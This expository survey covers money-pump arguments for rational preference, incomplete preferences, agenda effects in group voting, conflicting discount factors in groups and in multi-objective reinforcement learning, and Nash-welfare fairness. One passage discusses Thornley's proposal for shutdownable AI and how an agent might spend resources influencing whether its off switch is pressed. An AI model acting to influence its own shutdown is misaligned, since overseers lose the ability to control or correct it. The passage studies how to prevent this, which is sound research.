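Gustafsson considers several explanations of how she might refuse. If she acts against her preference, her action no longer serves any aim she has. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now wants to keep A, she avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences the argument was directed against. She might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it.

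A more limited policy is to refuse any trade that would complete a losing path. In the original pump, the candidate would accept two swaps and refuse the third, because it would return her to A after she had paid 3 in total. Gustafsson objects that by the third offer, the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. Her only options are C with 2 less and A with 3 less, and she prefers the second.

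The policy passes the test because she never pays for something she could have kept. But she started with A and has paid 2 for C, a contract she likes less, and the test does not count this as a failure.

Gustafsson's objections all rely on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open from there. Defenders of planning deny this principle.

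Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He regards resolve as a useful ability that people have to varying degrees, and sees no reason why rationality should require it. But he also denies that vulnerability to money pumps proves preferences irrational, and supports this with a case about beliefs.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her into giving a hypothesis a probability of only 1/2. She now thinks the hypothesis is 3/4 likely to be true if this happens. A bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair. The first costs 1 and returns 5 if she is brainwashed. The second costs 15 and returns 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if she is not brainwashed. Once brainwashed, she would value the second bet at only 10 and would sell it back for that price. She loses 1 whether or not she is brainwashed. If she is not, she loses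 her stake on the first bet. If she is, she gains 4 on the first and loses 5 on the second. Even if she foresees this, she will still lose money if the bookmaker is persistent and adds a small reward to each bet.

Her distrust of her future opinions is reasonable, but it costs her money. Rabinowicz concludes that an attitude can be both well founded and exploitable. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a person with cyclic preferences does not expect her judgment to get worse. So he adds the example of a married couple with shared assets, whom a trader can pump even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Nobody would call either spouse irrational for this, and he sees a person's successive decisions in much the same way.

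### Inconsistent behaviour that escapes the pump

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and asked what it requires of behaviour. An agent could be invulnerable by refusing all trades, so they also considered a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which concerns taking advantage of available opportunities. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

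A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how someone can choose inconsistently and still be safe from money pumps. When the candidate has to make a single choice between two contracts, she takes B over A, C over B and A over C. When she faces a series of offers, she first lists all the results she could reach. She crosses out any result that gives her the same contract as another but less money, picks one of those that remain, and makes the choices that lead to it. She therefore never ends up with a contract when she could have had the same one and more money. In particular, no dean can get her to pay to return to her original contract A, because "A and 3 less" is off the list whenever she could keep A for free.

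Her choices between pairs of contracts still form a cycle. The safeguard compares only the possible results of one series of offers, so it does not enforce transitivity, which concerns choices made in separate situations.

Cubitt and Sugden also state two conditions that do restore consistency when combined with maximal opportunism. Choices then follow a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Much of the argument for consistency must therefore depend on such additional conditions. In Gustafsson's argument, the additional condition is separability, which rules out the candidate's method because she sometimes has to carry out a plan she would rather abandon.

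Even requiring people to take every sure gain can be too strong. Gustafsson describes an infinite series of offers in which each swap brings more money, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. Someone who prefers more money to less must either stop at some point, giving up a sure gain, or accept every offer and lose money. Nothing is wrong with preferring more money to less, so Gustafsson counts only actual exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

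### Incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all rely on completeness, which is also the axiom with the most critics. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality does not require completeness.

Suppose someone cannot compare an apple (A) with an orange (B). This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer an apple plus a dollar (A+) to the orange. This person cannot compare A+ with B either, even though A+ is better than A.

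The person starts with A+, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost a dollar. The person could avoid this loss by refusing every swap to something they do not strictly prefer. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that a person who follows this policy can also miss a free dollar. If they start with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, they would refuse the first swap.

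Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and follows one that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the case above, the three plans at the start lead to A+, B and A. Once the person holds B, keeping it and taking A would both be acceptable if there had been no earlier choice. But the plan that leads to A was worse than the plan that leads to A+, so the rule excludes it and the person keeps B. Petersen proves that the rule makes an agent invulnerable, even under uncertainty.

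The drawback is that the choices a person is allowed to make depend on their history. Someone who began with the orange and never had the chance of A+ is allowed to swap it for the apple, but someone who gave up A+ is not, even though both have the same fruit, the same offer and the same preferences.

Gustafsson thinks this is hard to justify. A+ is gone, and the person does not prefer the orange to the apple, so it is unclear what would be wrong with taking the apple. In his view, the mistake would lie in the first swap, which risks a loss without any prospect of a result that the person prefers to A+. He then builds a pump that exploits this kind of caution. The person starts with A and receives four offers, each of which ends the series if accepted:

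1. Keep A for a fee of 1.
2. Keep A for a fee of 2.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay 1.

At the fourth offer, the person might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks ending with B and 1 less, with no chance of anything preferable to B, so a cautious person would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between having B and having A with 2 less, which are not comparable, so the person might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending with A and 2 less, with no chance of anything preferable to A and 1 less. So a cautious person accepts the first offer and pays 1 to keep an apple that was free.

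Petersen's rule also blocks this pump. At the fourth offer, "B and 1 less" is worse than the B that was available earlier, so the person refuses it and keeps A, and the danger that justified paying the fee never arises. The risk of losing money therefore gives no reason to favor either view, because Gustafsson's pump works only on someone who already accepts separability. The case for rejecting separability is stronger here than with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson grants that following a plan when one has no preference against it never requires acting against a preference, whereas being resolute in the cyclic case can.

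John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered with a pair of choices. When offered A, A+ and B, the agent may take either A+ or B, and so may an agent with a complete ranking that puts A+ and B level. If the options are then A+, B and a slightly improved B+, the agent with the complete ranking will always take B+, but Petersen's agent may still take A+.

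The dispute matters to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can switch off. An agent that cares whether the off switch is pressed has a reason to spend resources on influencing it. Thornley hopes to remove this reason by leaving gaps in the agent's preferences. Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent that holds A and can trade it for B, and then B for A+. The participant argued that an agent that foresees both trades has to give up A for B, although it cannot compare the two. If A and B differ in whether someone presses the switch, the agent is then influencing the switch. Petersen replied that the agent is free to end with either B or A+, and that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

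Incomplete preferences also cause trouble unrelated to money pumps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who would like one more apple and one more orange, but cannot say whether gaining four of one fruit would make up for losing two of the other. The consumer is offered a gamble in which a fair coin flip decides which fruit goes up by four and which goes down by two. On average the consumer gains one of each, which seems a reason to accept. But the consumer prefers neither possible result to the present situation, which seems a reason not to prefer the gamble. Lederman proves that, given a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both independence and the principle behind the second reason. He explores a theory that gives up independence.

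### Coherence and good choices

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid strategies that are worse than an available alternative. *Why not subagents* (an essay on agents with incomplete preferences) concludes that such systems will maximise utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this. The representation theorems apply to agents who already satisfy the axioms, and the step from avoiding losses to satisfying the axioms needs substantive assumptions that may be false. In a reply to *Why not subagents*, he adds that its argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted policy of vetoing trades. Petersen's rule is a counterexample to the general claim, because an agent with incomplete preferences can follow it and avoid such losses.

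Even if the prediction were right, it would not show whether such a system chooses well. An agent that wants to cause as much suffering as possible can rank all outcomes consistently and never pay to return to where it started. Neth's point that the axioms do not determine an agent's aims therefore applies to the pump test too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues similarly object, in the case of AI, that expected utility theory does not settle which preferences are acceptable.

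A defender can reply that the test was meant to give only a necessary condition. Gustafsson describes expected utility theory as a structural requirement on preferences, and he says his argument against cycles is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. A harmful agent that passes the test is therefore not an objection to his view, just as a valid argument with a false conclusion is not an objection to logic.

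This is a fair answer on Gustafsson's behalf, but it gives the candidate little guidance on how to fix her cycle. She can remove it by reversing any one of her three preferences. Reversing her preference for A over C gives the ranking C, B, A. Reversing C over B gives B, A, C, and reversing B over A gives A, C, B. All three rankings pass the test, and each puts a different contract first.

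## Group decisions taken one step at a time

Cyclic preferences like the job candidate's can arise in a group even when each member's own preferences are in perfect order. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo must choose among four options, x, y, a and b. Ann ranks them x, y, b, a. Ben ranks them a, x, y, b, and Cleo ranks them b, a, x, y. The group starts with x and votes on one replacement at a time:

- Ben and Cleo prefer a to x, so the group moves to a.
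- Ann and Cleo prefer b to a, so it moves to b.
- Ann and Ben prefer y to b, so it moves to y.

The voting ends there, and all three would rather have kept x.

No vote went against a unanimous preference. Pairwise majority voting meets the Pareto condition and would choose x over y, but in this order the group never votes between the two. Because the condition applies to pairs of options, it does not prevent the harm caused here by the sequence of votes.

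Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the four options win. The first two options on the list face each other, and the winner of each vote faces the next option. The order x, a, b, y elects y; the order y, x, a, b elects b; the order b, x, a, y elects a; and the order a, b, x, y elects x. The Borda count, which compares all four options at once, gives x 6 points, a 5, b 4 and y 3.

Voters who look ahead can avoid the worst result. In the order x, a, b, y, they know that b would lose the last vote to y, while a would win it. So the second vote is a choice between ending with a and ending with y, and Ben and Cleo choose a. The same reasoning applies to the first vote, where the group again prefers a to x, so it ends with a. The voters need to know one another's rankings to do this, and Cleo has to vote against b, her favourite. The order of the votes still matters, but the group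 no longer ends with something that everyone likes less than x.

### Majority rule in several dimensions

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, when options vary in several dimensions, as budgets do, this kind of drift can lead from any option to any other through a finite series of majority votes. He assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers options nearer to it, that everyone votes for whichever of two options they prefer, and that every option loses to some other option in a majority vote.

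For example, suppose three voters are deciding how much to change spending on schools and roads, in millions. One wants no change (0, 0), one wants 10 more for schools (10, 0), and one wants 10 more for roads (0, 10). The table shows four votes, starting from (3, 3), and each voter's distance from their ideal.

| Budget change (schools, roads) | No-change voter | Schools voter | Roads voter | Who votes for it |
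|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (start) |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Schools, roads |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | No-change, schools |
| (14, 4) | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | Schools, roads |
| (−13, 4) | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | No-change, roads |

The group ends up cutting 13 million from schools, which none of its three members wanted. The result is much further from each member's ideal than the starting point was, and more votes could move it further still.

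Every point can lose here because the three ideals form a triangle. Charles Plott had shown in 1967 that an unbeatable point requires an exceptional arrangement of preferences. With an odd number of voters, the point generally has to be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions from it. In a single dimension, the median voter's ideal cannot be beaten, as in the left-to-right case that Black described. McKelvey extended his theorem to many other kinds of preferences in 1979.

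The theorem proves only that a suitable sequence of votes exists. To use it, someone must control the proposals and know what everyone wants, and the voters must choose the option they prefer at each step without considering later votes. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how much power an agenda setter can have than of how far an ordinary committee's decisions will drift.

### Linked questions

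Groups also settle linked questions one after another, and the earlier answers limit the later ones. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) gives the example of a three-member government. One member wants to spend more on education and health, another on education and defence, and the third on health and defence. All three oppose higher taxes and agree that the government can afford two of the increases without a tax rise, but not three.

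The government follows the majority on each question unless its earlier decisions imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer. If it starts with taxes, it unanimously rejects a rise. It then approves more money for education and for health by two votes to one. A majority also supports more money for defence, but the government has to reject it because no money is left. If it leaves taxes until last, it approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, which every member opposed.

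Starting with taxes avoids that result, but the order can still do harm. The government adopts exactly the programme that the member who wanted education and health would have chosen alone. If it considered defence before health, it would instead adopt the programme of the member who wanted education and defence.

List proves that the order of decisions can reverse a group's answer to a question exactly when the group's initial views, taken together, contradict each other on it. Suppose three judges hear a contract case. One thinks that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it. Another accepts only that it existed, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also denies that both are true. Any two of these majority views rule out the third, so the court must decide whichever question comes last against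 the majority's view.

No way of combining the members' views can always prevent this while meeting three conditions:

- Members may hold any combination of views, as long as each member's views are complete and consistent.
- Every member counts equally.
- The process answers every question.

List's model also assumes that the group forms its initial view on each question by the same rule, based only on members' opinions about that question. The result depends largely on this kind of independence, as Arrow's theorem does. It also requires at least two separate questions and a third about whether both answers are yes. Under any such rule, the order of the questions matters for some sets of opinions, though not necessarily for all.

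Dropping any one of the three conditions offers a way out. A government that acts only on unanimous views gets the same result in any order, but each member can then block a decision. A large enough majority requirement prevents contradictory outcomes, though some questions may go unanswered and the order can still affect which ones. The budget example has four proposals and a rule linking them, so List's general formula requires more than four-fifths support, which means unanimity in a government of three. Letting one member decide everything also works, but the other members then have no say.

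The remaining solution depends on the pattern of opinion. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything, so its views are consistent and the order of the votes makes no difference. The three members of the government cannot line up this way, because each is alone in opposing one of the spending increases, and all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

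### Members with different time preferences

A group faces a further difficulty when it must choose between having something now and having more later. A discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility received a period from now. Suppose a group has two members, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. Each member's utility equals the amount the group receives, and the group averages their valuations.

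If the choice is between 10 now and 14 next period, the group takes the 10, because the later 14 is worth 12.6 to the patient member and 7 to the impatient one, which averages 9.8. If both dates move one period further away, the 10 is worth 7 on average and the 14 is worth 7.42, so the group prefers to wait.

The patient member prefers the 14 in both cases, and the impatient member prefers the 10. But the further away the amounts are, the less they matter to the impatient member, so the patient member's opinion has more influence on the average. If the group plans to wait for the 14 and then applies the same equal weights when the time comes, it will compare 10 with 9.8 and take the 10, abandoning its plan although nobody has learned anything new.

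A different formula cannot solve the problem. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider people who share a stream of consumption, each with a constant discount factor. They call a group's ranking of two streams time consistent if it does not change when the group adds the same period to the front of both, and does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. They prove that if the members' discount factors all differ, any smooth formula that is time consistent and respects unanimous preferences must copy one member's ranking. This covers the minimum of people's utilities as well as their sum. In Jackson and Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), fewer than 2 per cent of the people who chose for a group met a similar standard.

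An obvious compromise is to give the group its own discount factor, such as the members' average of 0.7. The group is then consistent, but it can reject something both members want. Suppose the group can gain 47 now and 100 in two periods if it gives up 140 next period.

| Discount factor | Gain now | Loss next period | Gain in two periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (patient member) | 47 | −126 | 81 | 2 |
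| 0.5 (impatient member) | 47 | −70 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.7 (the compromise) | 47 | −98 | 49 | −2 |

The impatient member likes the early gain, and the patient member likes the late one. The compromise gives each gain less weight than the member who values it most does. A similar offer exists for any group discount factor that matches no member's. Such an offer needs at least three periods, so this conflict can't appear when only two dates matter.

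Voting on the streams does not help either. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, one person cares only about the present, a second has a discount factor of 0.5, and a third values all periods equally. The group starts with equal consumption in three periods and considers two changes, A (+1, −6, +6) and B (+2, −6, +3). The first and third people prefer A to no change, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer no change to B. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, the person with the median discount factor does not reliably get their way. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever at least three people have the same utility function, no majority shares a discount factor, and there are no restrictions on the available streams.

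Their definition of time consistency is open to question. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that a group can keep to its plan without ranking future streams the same way at every date, by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. In the example with 10 and 14, the weights after one period are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 and 36 per cent. The later 14 is then worth 10.6, so the group waits as it planned.

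Millner and Heal's rule respects unanimous preferences and formally has no dictator, since nobody's weight ever reaches zero. But the weight shifts gradually to the patient member, and after ten periods the impatient member has less than 0.3 per cent of it. The patient member is then almost a dictator, because the group will nearly always do what that member wants on any new question about when to consume.

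Some evidence suggests that families behave this way. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a model with one shared discount factor and constant weights but found considerable support for weights that shift over time. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistency within households, but Millner and Heal interpret the same data as showing that households keep to their plans.

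### AI agents with several objectives

An AI agent that serves several people or pursues several goals faces the same problem. In reinforcement learning, designers usually give an agent a reward for each action in each situation, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted total. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that Markovian rewards are not enough to combine objectives consistently when their discount factors differ.

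Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 towards the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 towards the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
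| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. At the next step, however, the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which has the lowest total in the table.

Always playing is also the best plan under the play objective alone. Although the agent gives both objectives equal weight at every step, it acts as if work did not count at all. Checking the weights at any single step would not reveal the problem.

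Pitis's theorem rests on three main conditions. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. If two prospects rank equally on every objective, they must rank equally in the combined preference. The agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the first two conditions make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. The third gives the combination one discount factor at each step. Both results can hold only if every objective has that same discount factor, so no method of combining objectives meets all three conditions for every set of objectives when each objective has some influence.

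His solution is to let the weights depend on the agent's history, using the same formula as Millner and Heal. After one step of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work now is then worth 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent works.

Pitis's method requires the agent to remember only one additional number for each objective, whereas storing its whole history would create an enormous number of possible states. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent could just count steps.

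Other problems are harder to deal with. The designers must know the discount factor of each objective, or of each person the agent serves. The theory does not settle the discount factor of the combination. Pitis treats that choice as an open question of values and warns against picking a factor just because it seems to work. He also does not measure how much agents with ordinary rewards lose in realistic tasks. In his example, an agent that always works gets 3.00 instead of 3.20, a loss of about 6 per cent. Making a new plan at every step with the original weights causes a much larger loss.

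Consistency also lets the first period's preferences control all later ones. This is awkward if the agent serves several generations, or if the people it serves change their minds. Pitis suggests periodically resetting the weights or continually blending the accumulated weights with fresh ones. He tests blending in a variant where the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. If it keeps 98 per cent of the accumulated weights at each step, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then adopts the new pattern. By the standards of the first step, this is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200. If it keeps none, it plays for the first five steps and gets 2.635. These figures come from one small calculated example, not from a trained system.

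Pitis cites a 2023 theoretical paper by Skalse and Abate that also found limits to ordinary rewards, in tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk. Under his own result, the usual method still works when all objectives have the same discount factor. Designers who merge objectives often assume that they do, but he says they have not justified the assumption.

### Commitment, fixed agendas and reversals

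A group could avoid reversals by committing to its plan. McClennen proposes this for individuals, but it is hard to explain why a past plan should matter to a person who would now rather do something else. A group can give a better explanation, because some members may already have received their side of the bargain.

Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada to make the twins equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. Ada has a smaller say over what remains because she has already had more.

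This argument is weaker when the group's members change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract. Later citizens did not agree to the original plan and may have gained nothing from the early spending. Millner and Heal think such a country will probably weigh its citizens' opinions afresh each time, though they do not claim that it should.

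Commitment also needs something to enforce it. *Collective Self-Control* (2017) models an economy in which people are themselves time inconsistent and the government responds to voters. In this model, a government that makes only consumption decisions provides no commitment. The inconsistency has a different source from the one Jackson and Yariv study, but the result gives a reason to doubt that voting on spending as it comes up will make a group keep its plans.

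Fixing the agenda in advance prevents a chair from adapting it to the votes, but the fixed order can still be a bad one. Ann, Ben and Cleo would still end with y if they had agreed long ago to vote in the order x, a, b, y. List also shows that a fixed order leaves room for insincere voting. In his example of a government that votes on taxes first and defence last, if the member who wants more for health and defence cares most about defence, this member can vote against the health increase to save enough money for defence to pass. List proves that under majority voting, nobody has a reason to misreport their views in this way if every order would give the same result.

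A group with a fixed agenda can first remove any option that everyone likes less than some alternative. Ann, Ben and Cleo would then strike out y before they voted. But x, a and b still form a majority cycle, and whichever of them enters last will win. In the budget example, the same check would rule out the final cut to schools but leave a triangle of possible budgets, each of which loses to another budget in the triangle. In both cases, whoever sets the order can still choose among the remaining options.

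The remaining reply is to accept some inconsistency in order to count everyone. The size of the resulting loss depends on the case. In the choice between 10 and 14, the reversal leaves the group about 6 per cent worse off by the standards of its original plan, and a group might reasonably accept that to keep the impatient member's say from shrinking. Pitis's agent loses more than two-thirds of the possible total and gets nothing on the work objective.

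## Welfare formulas that pass their fairness and efficiency tests

A group that scores whole plans with a welfare function avoids the problems of voting one step at a time. But if a plan's results depend on chance, the group still has to decide whether to measure fairness before or after the results are known, and the two measures can conflict.

### Fairness before and after chance resolves

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an AI agent with two users. Under one policy, a coin toss in effect decides which user gets a reward of 1 and which gets nothing. Another policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the two users' rewards.

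| Policy | Expected rewards | Nash welfare of expected rewards | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steady | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The third column averages each user's rewards over many runs and then applies the formula. The fourth applies the formula to each run and then averages the scores. Someone gets nothing in every run of the coin toss, so every run scores 0. Fan and colleagues choose the measure in the fourth column so that a policy that is unfair in every run does not count as fair.

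The coin toss nevertheless does well on a respectable formal test. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for scoring a policy that serves several people:

- If a policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, it must score higher.
- It must make no difference who holds which reward function.
- When two policies are compared, only the ratio between each person's values under them may matter.
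- Between a better and a worse policy, some blend of the two must match any policy that scores in between.

Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare is essentially the only measure that meets all four axioms, provided that the agent always has at least four actions to choose from. The minimum, for example, fails the first axiom because it gives (4,4) and (4,9) the same score. But Mandal and Gan define a person's value as an expected reward, so the axioms don't cover what happens in a single run, and the coin toss counts as (0.5, 0.5).

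Developers also have a practical reason to prefer expected rewards. Computers can efficiently find the policy that maximizes the Nash welfare of expected rewards. Fan and colleagues prove, however, that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for expected Nash welfare in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Maximizing expected Nash welfare is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods fairly.

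The best defence of the coin toss comes from the economist Peter Diamond. In 1967 he argued that tossing a coin for a benefit is better than giving it to one person outright, because the toss gives the other person a fair chance. He was criticising Harsanyi's weighted sum, which with equal weights is 1 in both cases. Expected Nash welfare is also the same in both cases, at 0, but the Nash welfare of expected rewards rises from 0 for the outright gift to 0.5 for the toss. If two patients need the same kidney, no steady policy is available, and a measure that scores a lottery the same as favouritism is a poor guide.

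Even when a steady policy is available, both users will prefer the toss if they care only about their own expected reward, which is 0.5 with the toss and 0.49 with the steady policy. Expected Nash welfare still ranks the steady policy higher, and would do so even if that policy gave each user only 0.01. A rule that secures fairness in every run can therefore violate the Pareto condition when people judge their prospects in advance.

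Diamond's view creates a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose the first user wins. The expected rewards are now (1,0), with a Nash welfare of 0, and a new toss would raise the Nash welfare back to 0.5. A planner who recalculates at this point will toss again, and will keep tossing without ever handing over the reward. To avoid this, the planner has to count the chance of winning that the loser already had.

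### Fairness over many rounds

If the same choice comes up repeatedly, taking turns can be better than either policy. Over two rounds, taking turns gives each user a total of 1, while the steady policy gives each 0.98. Two independent tosses leave one user with nothing half the time. But taking turns requires keeping track of past choices. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that buys a household's groceries and needs a record of who got their favourite dessert last week. They show that policies that ignore the past can fall far short of the best expected Nash welfare when there are many users.

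Judging each round separately can produce a large imbalance over time. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a cake and a doughnut in every round. Alice gets 0.2 from a cake and 0.5 from a doughnut, and Bob gets 0.3 and 0.5. If Alice has the doughnut, she gets 0.5 and Bob gets 0.3. If Bob has it, she gets 0.2 and he gets 0.5. The sum, the minimum and the product all favour giving the doughnut to Alice, so she gets it every time. After ten rounds she has 5 and Bob has 3. A rule that maximises the smaller running total would instead give Bob the doughnut in the second round, leaving Alice with 0.7 and Bob with 0.8 after two rounds.

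Counting all past gains can also seem unfair. Suppose a rule gives away one unit each round, Alice is alone for the first ten rounds, and then Bob arrives. If the rule equalises running totals, it gives Bob every unit for the next ten rounds, even though Alice's early gains took nothing away from him.

Kumar and Yeoh propose a compromise in which past rewards gradually lose weight. If rewards lose a tenth of their weight every round, Alice's ten units count as about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he catches up after five rounds. This also makes learning easier. Unweighted totals can grow without limit, so an agent that tracks them has to learn about more and more situations. At the one-tenth rate, nobody's weighted total can exceed ten times the largest possible reward for one round.

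Kumar and Yeoh also appeal to psychological research in which people forgive old wrongs as time passes. But an imbalance does not become fair because people forget it. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say a full memory is especially relevant to health care and education funding, where old disparities can matter a great deal.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Part of the case for the coin toss was that both users preferred it, and they agreed about the odds. Unanimity is less convincing when people support the same plan only because they disagree about the facts.

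*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. The Pareto condition therefore requires society to rank the duel above no duel.

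A duellist with these payoffs should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six. The two men cannot both have such a chance, so no single probability justifies both decisions to fight. If their payoffs are comparable, they add up to −4 whoever wins.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. He gives an example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997. The people of a poor country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to pay.

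Mongin starts from the idea that an impartial observer needs reasons to rank one option above another. A preference alone is not such a reason, so the observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences. In the bridge case those reasons contradict each other, and the observer has nothing else to go on. Mongin concludes only that the unanimous preference does not settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

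Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many of these cases whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and disagree about which of two outcomes is better. Suppose a group must follow every unanimous preference, which looks like a minimal demand of democracy, and must also satisfy the same axioms of expected utility theory as its members. Because of these cases, under some technical conditions, the group then has to copy one member's probabilities or utilities, which is a form of dictatorship.

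Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this by applying the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that a group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights, the group in the duel assigns each man a 50% chance of winning and ranks having no duel above having one.

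*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less drastic test. A unanimous preference passes only if there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer the same option. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

- Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. This passes, because no uncertain facts are involved.
- Ann thinks the price of oil will probably be above $100 in a year, Bill thinks it probably won't, and they bet a dollar on it. This fails, because no shared probability makes the bet attractive to both.
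- Agnes puts her start-up's chance of success at 90 per cent but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, puts it at 30 per cent and provides $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. This passes, because both would want the deal even if they agreed on the odds.

The duel fails for the same reason as the oil bet. A regulator who knew what people wanted could apply this test without knowing their beliefs.

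Agreement about the probabilities is not always enough either. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each of them privately whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both answer "odd". Because the other person's ball is probably black, each would give this answer only after drawing a white ball. The observer can therefore infer that both balls were white and that the number is even. Averaging the two opinions would still give a probability of 90 per cent to the number being odd.

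*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem for the restricted Pareto condition, which can force a group to follow a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their information. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool it for them.

These arguments are compatible with leaving people free to act on their own beliefs. The 2004 paper on the duel argues only against using the two men's agreement to justify it, not for forbidding it. A defender of the Pareto condition can add that beliefs are part of a person's outlook, and that planners who set them aside need some reason to trust their own judgment more. This defence is stronger for a private bet between two willing people than for a bridge that affects everyone.

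### Agents that settle bets between their owners

The defence is even stronger when nothing can happen until people agree on a plan. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers two parties who might build one AI agent to act for both. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the idea and tests it in a simulation.

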